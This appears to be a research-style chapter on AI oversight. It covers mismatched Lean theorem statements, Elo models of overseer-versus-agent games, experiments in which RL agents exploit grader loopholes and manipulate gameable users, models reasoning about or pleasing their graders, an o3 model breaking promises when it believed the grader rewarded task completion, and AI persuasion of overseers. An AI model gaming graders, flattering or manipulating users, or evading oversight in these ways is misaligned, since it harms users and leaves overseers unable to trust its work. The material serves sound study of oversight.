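*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that no checker can tell whether the statement proved is the one people had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. A two-line version that overlooks this is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, yet Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but an error that made the theorem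 too easy would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

Buzzard also looked at 290 papers that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so this was not gaming. Still, an overseer who approved every paper with valid Lean code would have approved papers whose main theorems had not been checked in Lean.

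The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was reliable. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had presented a formal version more than a year before the proof, and experts had vetted the one in Mathlib. After the release, the communities put that statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, so an agent could not have passed this test by proving something easier.

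A statement can also be hard to check. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean in October 2026, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. As of the Xena post, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

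Most work has no exact statement to check against. Codex's lookup table could pass for a C compiler because the visible tests did not fully describe what a compiler should do. When an overseer has to rely on judgement, the agent's skill can matter a great deal.

### Oversight as a contest between two ratings

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how much it matters by treating oversight as a game. One player, the overseer, tries to catch or see through the other, the agent, and each game ends with a winner. Every model plays both roles against the others, and gets separate ratings for overseeing, $E_G$, and for evading oversight, $E_H$. The overseer's chance of winning follows from the usual Elo formula:

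$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an agent with an equal rating, and a 76% chance if its rating is 200 points higher. It is useful to rate a model's skill at overseeing and at deceiving separately, because a model that is good at spotting lies may be bad at telling them.

The researchers then asked how each rating depends on general skill, for which they used the Chatbot Arena rating $g$. They assume a line with two flat ends:

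$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + m\,(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$ the player is too weak to play the game, and above $g_2$ more general skill no longer helps. In between, each extra point of general skill adds $m$ points to the rating in the game. Engels and colleagues tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings were flat at first, then rose, and levelled off once the models had found the best strategy.

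### Where the overseer's chance falls to one half

The model implies a formula for the gap at which the overseer wins half its games. Engels and colleagues don't write it out, but it takes only a few steps. Suppose both players are on the sloping part of their lines. The overseer has general rating $x$ and the agent has $x + D$, so $D$ is the capability gap. Write $m_G$ and $m_H$ for the slopes of the overseeing and evading lines, and $b_G$ and $b_H$ for their intercepts (the ratings at $x = 0$, which can be any convenient reference point). Then

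$$E_G = b_G + m_G\,x, \qquad E_H = b_H + m_H\,(x + D)$$

and the overseer's lead in the game is

$$E_G - E_H = (b_G - b_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,x - m_H D$$

The overseer wins half the time when this lead is zero, which happens at

$$D^* = \frac{(b_G - b_H) + (m_G - m_H)\,x}{m_H}$$

When the slopes are equal, the term in $x$ disappears and the result depends only on the gap. If both slopes are 1 and the game gives the overseer a 200-point advantage, the overseer wins 76% of games at a gap of 0, 50% at 200, 24% at 400 and 9% at 600. The overseer's odds fall smoothly, by a factor of ten for every 400 points added to the gap.

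When the slopes are unequal, a gap that is safe for one overseer can leave another with almost no chance of success. The next table keeps the 200-point advantage at the reference point and shows a stronger overseer 400 points above that point, assuming the lines stay straight.

| Slopes | Overseer's wins at a gap of 200, at the reference point | The same, 400 points higher | 50% point, at the reference point | The same, 400 points higher |
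|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 50% | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Overseeing 1, evading 0.5 | 64% | 85% | 400 | 800 |
| Overseeing 0.5, evading 1 | 50% | 24% | 200 | 0 |

In the last row, general skill helps evasion more than oversight. The stronger overseer has lost its advantage and wins only half its games against an agent of equal general skill. So the same size of gap may be safe with one generation of models but not with the next.

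The 50% point may also not exist. If general skill doesn't help the agent evade, $m_H$ is zero and a wider gap makes no difference. A sound proof checker comes close to this when it is given the right statement to check, because it rejects invalid proofs however skilled the agent is. The upper plateau can also rule out a 50% point. If it keeps even the best possible evader's rating in the game below the overseer's, the overseer wins more than half the time against any agent.

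### What happened in Debate and Mafia

Engels and colleagues fitted these lines to four games, using models with general ratings between 1103 and 1377. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the overseer judges which is right. Models with higher general ratings were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. The pattern was similar on three of the four question sets. On the fourth, neither rating changed much.

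Engels and colleagues find this promising, since it suggests that an overseer could withstand very persuasive agents. But they expected the flat line, because debate is adversarial. When both debaters improve, each can use the extra skill to expose the other's errors. An agent that seeks approval for a single action usually has no opponent, so the result doesn't rule out that greater skill would help it.

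In their version of Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and one Mafia member as the agent. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and vote someone out. Both ratings rose with general skill, but the villagers' rose faster, so by the formula above, stronger villagers should tolerate a larger gap. In one of the other two games, general skill helped the agent evade oversight, and in the other it made little difference to evasion. The estimated success rates in those two games were no higher than 10% at a 400-point gap.

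At that gap the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate and 13.5% for Mafia. Neither figure describes one overseer facing one agent, because the researchers allowed for nested oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. With $n$ stages, each stage has to cross only $D/n$ points, but every stage must succeed, so

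$$p_{\text{total}} = p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_n$$

In the example with equal slopes and a 200-point advantage, a single stage crosses a 400-point gap 24% of the time. Two 200-point stages each succeed 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. With three stages, the overall rate falls to 21%. The published figures use the number of stages that works best. Since one stage is always an option, a single overseer in Mafia would have at most a 13.5% chance of success under the fitted model. The researchers add that real stages may depend on each other, in which case multiplying the probabilities would be wrong.

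In Debate, a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The 400-point gap may not have caused this result. If the debaters' line were exactly flat, the formula would give a single judge the same chance of success at every gap, and a result near 50% would mean that the judge was weak even with no gap.

The figure for Mafia has a different problem. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win outside Debate. But suppose that the villagers ignored the discussion and drew lots each day to decide whom to vote out. If the game begins at night, five players are left on the first day and three on the second, so the villagers win with probability

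$$\frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{3} \approx 47\%$$

If the game begins by day, villagers who vote at random win about 38% of the time. A success rate of 13.5% or less would mean that talking to a much stronger liar left the villagers worse off than voting at random. This could happen, since a persuasive liar can turn villagers against each other. The low rate could also mean that the straight lines don't extend that far. The ratings of the models tested span only 274 points, so any result for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation.

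### From winning a game to informative approval

What a 50% chance of winning means for training depends on the game. In Debate, it means that the judge's choice carries no information about which answer is right. In a game where the overseer inspects one action and wins by catching a cheat, 50% could be useful or useless, because the result depends only on how the overseer treats bad actions, and an overseer who rejects everything would never lose.

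Suppose an overseer catches 80% of bad actions and so has a false positive rate of 0.2. Training on its approval improves the agent if the overseer also approves 60% of good actions, but makes the agent worse if it approves only 10% of them. The overseer wins 80% of the games in both cases, so approval does not, in general, stop being informative at the 50% point. Researchers would have to measure approval of good and bad actions at each capability gap to find where it does.

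Chatbot Arena's general ratings are based on which answers people prefer, and Engels and colleagues suspect that some of them reflect a talent for pleasing people more than intelligence. That would confound a study of how agents win approval, because a rating meant to measure intelligence would partly measure the ability to win approval. If pleasing voters and getting past an overseer draw on the same talent, an agent's rating may predict evasion well without showing much about what happens when agents simply become more intelligent.

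A single rating for each overseer also hides differences between agents. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compared seven judges on 200 questions, each with a correct answer and a flawed one. GPT-4o wrote the original flawed answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new ones to the same instructions. An automatic check rated the two sets about equally subtle, but all seven judges were less accurate on Claude's errors, by 17.8 points on average. The ranking of the judges stayed largely the same, so we may be able to use a rating to pick the better overseer but not to predict how often it will succeed against a new agent.

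The models in the four games were also following prompts and had not been trained to win. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that training them to behave adversarially would be more realistic, but they couldn't do this for every model because many were proprietary. An agent in training can learn from its overseer's verdicts which tricks work, which would probably raise its rating for evasion without changing its general rating. In the example with equal slopes, a 200-point rise in the evasion rating would move the 50% point from a gap of 200 to a gap of zero, so only experiments that vary the gap under training can show where the 50% point really lies.

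## Whether agents that understand their overseers better game them more

An agent can learn to exploit its overseer's mistakes without knowing that it has an overseer. Egashira and colleagues trained models that learned to write "python" without having to work out why the checker accepted it, because training makes whatever earns approval more common. We can call this route reinforcement.

An agent with some picture of its overseer has two more ways to game approval. One is inference, where the agent works out from the task what a grader would probably check and aims for that on its first attempt. The other is tailoring, where it picks up signs of who is judging this particular action and adjusts to that evaluator. If agents that understand their overseers better also game them more, the extra gaming should come mainly through inference and tailoring, because reinforcement works on whatever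 the agent happens to produce and doesn't require it to understand the overseer.

### What it is worth to know the overseer

The argument for expecting more gaming starts from a standard result in decision theory, that free information never hurts someone who uses it optimally. Suppose that overseers come in several types, and write $A(a,\theta)$ for the approval that action $a$ gets from an overseer of type $\theta$. An agent that doesn't know the type has to pick one action for all of them. An agent that knows the type can pick the best action for each, so it does at least as well on average:

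$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a A(a,\theta)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[A(a,\theta)\big]$$

The informed agent could always ignore what it knows and take the action that the uninformed agent takes, so it can't do worse.

This step assumes that the agent maximizes approval, which trained agents do only roughly. It also assumes that the information takes no effort to use and that the overseer does not react to the agent having it. An overseer who marked down all work from an agent that had studied their past verdicts would violate the last assumption.

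Even if all this holds, the result is only about approval. To conclude that true value falls, we must also assume that the extra approval comes from the overseer's errors. It could also come from the agent better understanding what the overseer intends.

Take two overseers, A and B, who are equally likely to judge the agent's work:

| Action | Approval from A | Approval from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
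| General-purpose | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tailored to A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tailored to B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An agent that doesn't know who is judging takes the general-purpose action and earns 0.7, while one that knows tailors its action to the judge and earns 0.9.

Suppose first that the general-purpose action is honest work and the tailored actions are two kinds of flattery, each of which works on one overseer and annoys the other. An agent that learns which overseer it has switches from honest work to flattery, and the true value of its action drops from, say, 0.7 to 0.2.

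Now suppose the overseer has asked for a summary of a medical study, and A is a doctor and B is a patient. The general-purpose action is a summary pitched between them, and the tailored actions are summaries written for one or the other. Here approval matches true value, because a summary is more useful when it suits its reader. The same knowledge resolves an ambiguous request and raises true value from 0.7 to 0.9. The approval scores are identical in the two examples, so a developer who saw only the scores could not tell whether the agent was flattering the overseer or giving them a more useful answer.

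Partial knowledge of the overseer may not change an agent's behavior until it passes a threshold. If the agent is right about the overseer with probability $q$, tailoring earns $0.9q + 0.3(1-q)$, which exceeds the 0.7 from honest work only when $q$ is above two thirds. An agent that is 60% sure stays with honest work, and one that is 80% sure switches to flattery and earns 0.78. Gaming could therefore appear suddenly as agents get better at reading their overseers, and tests on weaker agents would not reveal it in advance.

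Knowing who is judging helps the agent game approval only where overseers' errors differ. If A and B both approved the same flattery at 0.8, the agent would flatter without knowing which of them was judging. Keeping the overseer's identity secret therefore protects against errors peculiar to one person, but not against errors that most people share. It doesn't help a developer who uses the same judge throughout training, since the agent has only one overseer to learn about.

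### Which flaw an agent finds first

Reinforcement alone finds some flaws much sooner than others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw an agent would exploit first, before training began. Training can reinforce a trick only if the agent produces it and the judge then accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates to get the trick's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

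$N$ is the number of answers in each training step (256 in the experiments), $p$ is the share of the agent's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the trick. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of times per step that the trick earns a reward.

A trick can have the highest exposure without being the one the agent uses most or the one the judge accepts most often. Suppose the agent uses one trick in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 20% of the time. For a second trick the rates are 1.2% and 90%, and for a third they are 0.3% and 95%. Their exposures are about 2.0, 2.8 and 0.7, so the second trick should win.

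Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train an agent, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. In each run, one of seven language-model judges compared the agent's answers with a reference answer. The researchers tracked 14 known tricks, all answers containing no mathematics, such as stray symbols, bare claims to be correct, or text written to look like an instruction to the grader. On its own, the agent produced these only 19 times in 174,760 answers. So before the main training, the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that included every trick, with each trick making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting agents so that each trick appeared once at each level. How often the agent used a trick therefore did not depend on how easily the trick fooled the judge, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

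A trick counted as exploited when the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and still passed had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12. It had the highest false positive rate in only six, and it was the agent's most frequent trick in only two. In five runs, neither was true.

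Exploitation began after a trick had earned a few hundred rewards, so the trick that collected rewards fastest was exploited first. This explains why the product predicts so well. The researchers also tested predictions they had recorded in advance. In six runs, they planted only two tricks, chosen so that exposure favored one while either the judge's error rate or the agent's habits favored the other. Exposure correctly predicted which trick the agent would exploit in all six runs, and roughly when exploitation would start. In four runs that repeated earlier ones with one trick blocked, exposure predicted the exploited trick three times, and the judge's error rate never did.

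A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a misleading guide to how easily it could be exploited. One judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was only 93.3% accurate but was exploited in just one run, because it accepted the tricks less often.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems, those that the untrained agent had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the agent exploited a flaw on hard problems and none on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The explanation lies in how GRPO compares answers. In a group of eight answers of which the judge approves a share $q$, each approved answer is reinforced with a strength of

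$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

That is 1.87 when the judge approves 20% of answers, as is typical in the early steps on hard problems, and 0.69 when it approves 65%, as on easy ones. A trick that passes on a hard problem is often the only approved answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

A trick also has to pass more often than the agent's average answer, and on easy problems that average is already high because honest work often passes. This requirement also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked trick. The judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the agent's answers overall, so the trick gained almost nothing. The easy and hard problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not fully explain the contrast between them.

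Exposure predicts only which trick the agent adopts first. In six runs another trick took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first trick fills most of the agent's answers, the average acceptance rate is close to that trick's own, so training favours tricks that the judge accepts more often. Longer training therefore tends to move the agent towards tricks that exploit the judge's worst flaws, as long as the agent still produces them occasionally. In one run, the agent had already stopped using a trick that the judge accepted more often, and that trick never came back.

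These results give reasons to expect both less and more gaming from stronger agents. A stronger agent solves more of its problems, so it has less use for empty answers, and any trick has to beat a higher average. But developers usually give stronger agents harder problems, which lowers the average again. An agent that can reason about its judge also doesn't have to find a trick by chance. If an agent uses each of ten tricks in 0.1% of its answers, and the judge accepts only one of them, 90% of the time, that trick has an exposure of 0.23. If the agent can guess which trick will work and uses it in 1% of its answers, the exposure rises to 2.3 even though the judge is no worse. That is above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which any trick took hold in the main runs. Lyu and colleagues did not test this, since they used one small agent and planted the tricks themselves.

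### An agent that could tell its users apart

Researchers had seen tailoring emerge in training two years earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as returning to a drug, and rated its single reply. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few "gameable" users, whose descriptions implied they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to act on the urge.

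Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the agent learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else properly. It learned this even without being told that these users were gullible, as long as their descriptions differed in some way from the others'.

The flattery example shows why this is easy to miss. If 2% of users approve flattery at 0.9 and the rest at 0.3, an agent that flatters everyone earns 0.31 on average, far below the 0.7 for honest work. An agent that flatters only the 2% earns 0.704, only 0.004 more than honest work. But with those users, flattery earns 0.2 more than honesty, so training reinforces it whenever one of them appears. The trained models also scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which contain few conversations that trigger the behaviour.

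Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In a booking task, however, the agent stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking.

The users in these experiments were language models, and the agent understood them only in the sense that it spotted a cue in the text. Tailoring its behavior to a user evidently takes little insight when the cue is that plain. The researchers expect paid raters to be harder to target, because the agent usually doesn't know who will rate it and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. That protection disappears if the raters chat with the agent, since the conversation reveals something about them.

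### Models that reason about their graders

Recent frontier models reason about how people or programs will grade them, and they do so more as training goes on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, studied the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming", which is reasoning about rewards, graders or monitors that are not part of the scenario the model has been given, became more common on both engineering tasks and alignment tests. The share of answers to alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tests.

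On a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer thinking does not explain the increase. After the later stages of training, metagaming on that test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing those thoughts down. They also report that successful reward hacking remained very rare in training while metagaming increased.

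Anthropic looked for unwritten reasoning of this kind in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. These descriptions can be false, so the researchers checked the results with a simpler method. In coding tasks where they thought the model might exploit a grader, signs of grader awareness increased during training. Most showed only that the model expected to be graded, but some suggested that it was choosing its actions to please the grader.

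When the researchers suppressed this awareness, the model became less likely to present small decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or announce that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell, while its solutions mostly stayed the same, so at least part of the reward came from presentation habits that Anthropic does not consider clearly desirable. This looks like a mild form of single-step approval gaming that depends on the model's understanding of the grader. It may not affect users much, since the researchers found little grader awareness when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. They ran all these analyses on a different version of the model from the one released.

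A more direct experiment would change what a model believes about its grader and observe its behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by fine-tuning models on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. The problem raised by the medical summary applies here too, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it to please the grader or because it infers that users also like it. The researchers therefore gave the grader and either the users or the developer opposite preferences, so that the model could not satisfy both.

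In one test, an o3 model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needed to finish its task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another had read that the grader rewards honesty and that leadership wants the task finished. Late in o3's capabilities training, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With a model from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later models also followed the grader's preferences more strongly in a test about falsifying reports and on harmless matters of coding style. Their choices between users and leadership changed much less.

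The later model lied when it believed the grader rewarded finished work, and almost always kept its word when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this follows the grader's standard as it understands it, including any mistakes it knows the standard contains.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, gpt-oss-120b, learning what the grader preferred changed the model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before that training. In the other, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15. Reinforcement for gaming a grader can therefore make a model more attentive to graders in general, and so more likely to infer what they want. The evidence that this attention grows in ordinary training comes from a single run, in which the model became more capable while graders were rewarding it, so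 we can't tell how much each contributed.

Models that are aware of a grader do not always cheat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model mentioned graders more often in coding environments than in alignment ones, and about as often as the earlier Opus 5 did on matched coding tasks. Yet its rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about graders in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure. It also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning, so counts based on written reasoning may miss more cases in newer models.

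### Learning what the overseer meant

A stronger model might also use its understanding to avoid repeating an overseer's mistakes. This is the hope behind weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and find that the strong model can outperform the weaker one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023), which introduced the approach, argues that the strong model should already understand the task, so the labels only have to bring out what it knows. A strong model that has learned the intended task should then disagree with the weaker model's labels where they are wrong.

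Suppose a weak teacher labels yes-or-no questions and gets 20% of them wrong at random. A student that answers every question correctly agrees with 80% of the labels. No rule can do better on new questions, because nothing predicts the errors, so the student imitates the teacher best by answering correctly. But if the teacher instead always misreads questions with a double negative, a student that learns this habit can agree with every label. A stronger student may be better at learning it.

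*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model outperforms its weak teacher by at least the amount on which they disagree. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Let $f$ be the truth, $w$ the teacher's labels and $s$ the closest match to those labels that the student can learn. If the truth is also something the student can learn, and any average of two things it can learn is another, then

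$$\|s-f\|^2 \;\le\; \|w-f\|^2 - \|w-s\|^2$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The improvement comes from teacher errors that the student fails to reproduce. A student flexible enough to copy the labels exactly would have $s = w$, so it would never disagree with the teacher or improve on it. The same paper warns against training the strong model for too long, because it starts to fit the weak labels too closely.

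These results are evidence that a more capable model can use its extra ability to understand what an overseer meant. They don't carry over directly to an agent trained on approval, because that agent chooses its own actions and gains whenever the overseer scores one of them too high. When a student imitates labels, someone else chooses the questions, and the student loses as much by scoring an answer too high as by scoring it too low.

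Suppose a teacher wrongly approves any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 1% of the answers in a set of examples are bad ones with that phrase. A student that learns the true standard still agrees with 99% of the teacher's labels, so it has little to gain from learning the teacher's mistake. But an agent trained on the teacher's approval can put the phrase in every answer and win approval every time, so it gains more from learning the mistake than from any honest skill.

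Developers often use both methods in turn. They fit a reward model to people's ratings, which is imitation, and then train an agent to get high scores from it. The reward model may capture what the raters meant better than their individual ratings do, which would leave the agent fewer errors to exploit. But the agent is still rewarded for finding any that remain.

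## Whether more capable agents are more persuasive to an overseer

A more capable agent can probably explain its good actions to its overseer better, but it can also make its bad actions seem more justified.

### Explaining and persuading

Persuasion here means raising an overseer's approval of an action above the action's true value. A good explanation can also raise approval without changing the action, but it corrects an overseer who had underrated the action, so approval ends up closer to the true value.

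A single message often doesn't reveal whether the agent is explaining its action or just winning approval for it, so we have to compare how its messages affect approval of good and bad actions. Suppose an overseer approves 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. If the agent's messages raise the first rate to 95% and leave the second unchanged, they are explanations, and the gap between the rates grows from 60 points to 75. If they raise the rates to 95% and 50%, the overseer approves just as many good actions, but the gap shrinks to 45 points. A study that reports only how much its listeners changed their minds doesn't let us distinguish these cases.

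### The most a rational overseer will approve

Bayesian persuasion, an economic model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011, describes how far a persuader can move someone who reasons perfectly. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies it to AI. In the model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and tells the receiver in advance the rule for what it will say in each case. The receiver hears the message, updates their belief by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) and then acts.

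Let the agent be the sender and the overseer the receiver. A share $g$ of the agent's actions is good, and the overseer approves an action only if the probability that it is good is at least $c$. If the overseer's beliefs are correct on average, at least a share $c$ of the approved actions must be good. The approved good actions can't outnumber the good actions there are, so if $P$ is the share of all actions that the overseer approves,

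$$c\,P \;\le\; \Pr(\text{good and approved}) \;\le\; g \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad P \le \frac{g}{c}$$

With 30% good actions and a threshold of 50%, approval can't exceed 60%, however capable the agent is.

An agent can reach this ceiling. Out of 100 actions, it recommends all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the recommended actions are good, so the overseer is exactly 50% confident that each is good and approves all 60. The overseer knows that the other 40 are bad and rejects them. The overseer's average confidence across all 100 actions is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$, which is the true share of good actions. A persuader can make a rational overseer more confident in some actions and less confident in others, but cannot raise the average.

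Persuasion wins the agent many more approvals here than complete honesty, which would win approval for only 30 actions. But the overseer approves every good action and only 43% of the bad ones, so approval is still informative, and training on it would still improve the agent. Approval stays informative whenever the overseer's confidence threshold is higher than the share of actions that are good. If 60% of the agent's actions were good and the threshold were still 50%, the overseer would approve everything unless given a reason not to, and the agent could win full approval by saying nothing useful. A rational overseer therefore has to become stricter as the agent improves for approval to keep guiding training.

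The premise most likely to fail in training is that the overseer knows the agent's rule. Every training update can change how the agent argues, and the overseer isn't told when it does. Suppose the overseer last assessed the agent when it could make a convincing case for only 30 of its 70 bad actions. After more training, it can make one for all 70. The overseer still treats each recommendation as 50% likely to be right, so they approve all 100 actions. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are now both 100%, so approval carries no information about which actions are good.

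An overseer who assumed the opposite, that the agent would recommend any action, good or bad, would learn nothing from a recommendation. Knowing only that 30% of actions are good, they would approve none. The same messages can therefore get every action approved or none, depending on what the overseer believes about the agent.

The overseer could correct their picture by thoroughly investigating a sample of approved actions, if they are able to. This can take a while to reveal a problem, and training continues in the meantime. Among 20 approved actions, we would expect six good ones rather than ten, but an agent whose recommendations really were right half the time would do that badly or worse about 6% of the time.

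Information about the persuader seems to protect people in practice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they had been told it intended to persuade them. Because 95.7% of the chatbot's claims were above the study's threshold for accuracy, the warning did not work merely by making people wary of false claims.

### Scale and training in political persuasion

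The largest experiments on people concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns in which the model argued for it. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

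Across all models, persuasion rose by 1.59 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computation used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This gain is modest compared with the average persuasive effect of about 9.4 points. The relationship was clearest among open-source models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, where each tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had given further training in their own ways, it added 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so more computation may have had no effect.

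Post-training, the training that follows pretraining and shapes a model's behavior, could make a larger difference than scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. On the fitted trend, scaling a model up a hundredfold would add only 3.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also optimized models for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener's view, then had a model write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive, and it made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' finished models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate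 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made no reliable difference.

Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, an agent learned from rewards which users would accept bad advice, and treated them differently. The political models mostly received facts such as a listener's age, party and initial opinion, which may be of little use for predicting what would change that person's mind.

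Political positions have no true value to compare with approval, but the accuracy of the arguments gives some indication of whether the models were explaining or persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

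| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open-source models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Prompting a model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 points on average | −16 points for the newer GPT-4o |

Scale alone had no such cost. Among the models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

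The false claims were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of claims did matter, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Making many claims could also work on an overseer judging an agent's action, since an overseer with limited time will check a smaller share of them.

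Newer models remain persuasive, but their ranking doesn't simply follow general ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In the first study, conversations with the models raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (18.8), although Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a demanding test of expert knowledge. Prompting GPT-4.1 to use information, which had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, lowered its effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

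Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier experiment in a similar setting supports this, since it used older models and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. But the comparison with a video doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because the video lasted at most a minute and wasn't interactive.

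*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) made the comparison fairer by having humans and AI use the same chat format. The human persuaders, who included elite debaters, discussed UK policy with people and earned bonuses based on how they performed relative to the AI. The AI was still more persuasive. Human experts are therefore no longer a reliable upper limit on the persuasion an overseer might face, but we can't infer from this result how fast persuasiveness grows with capability.

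Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. They also found no significant difference between model families (GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3). This is weak evidence against an effect of capability, since it rests on 12 results from studies with different topics and formats. After adjusting for topic and format, they found GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 models, but they warn that the adjusted analysis may fit noise.

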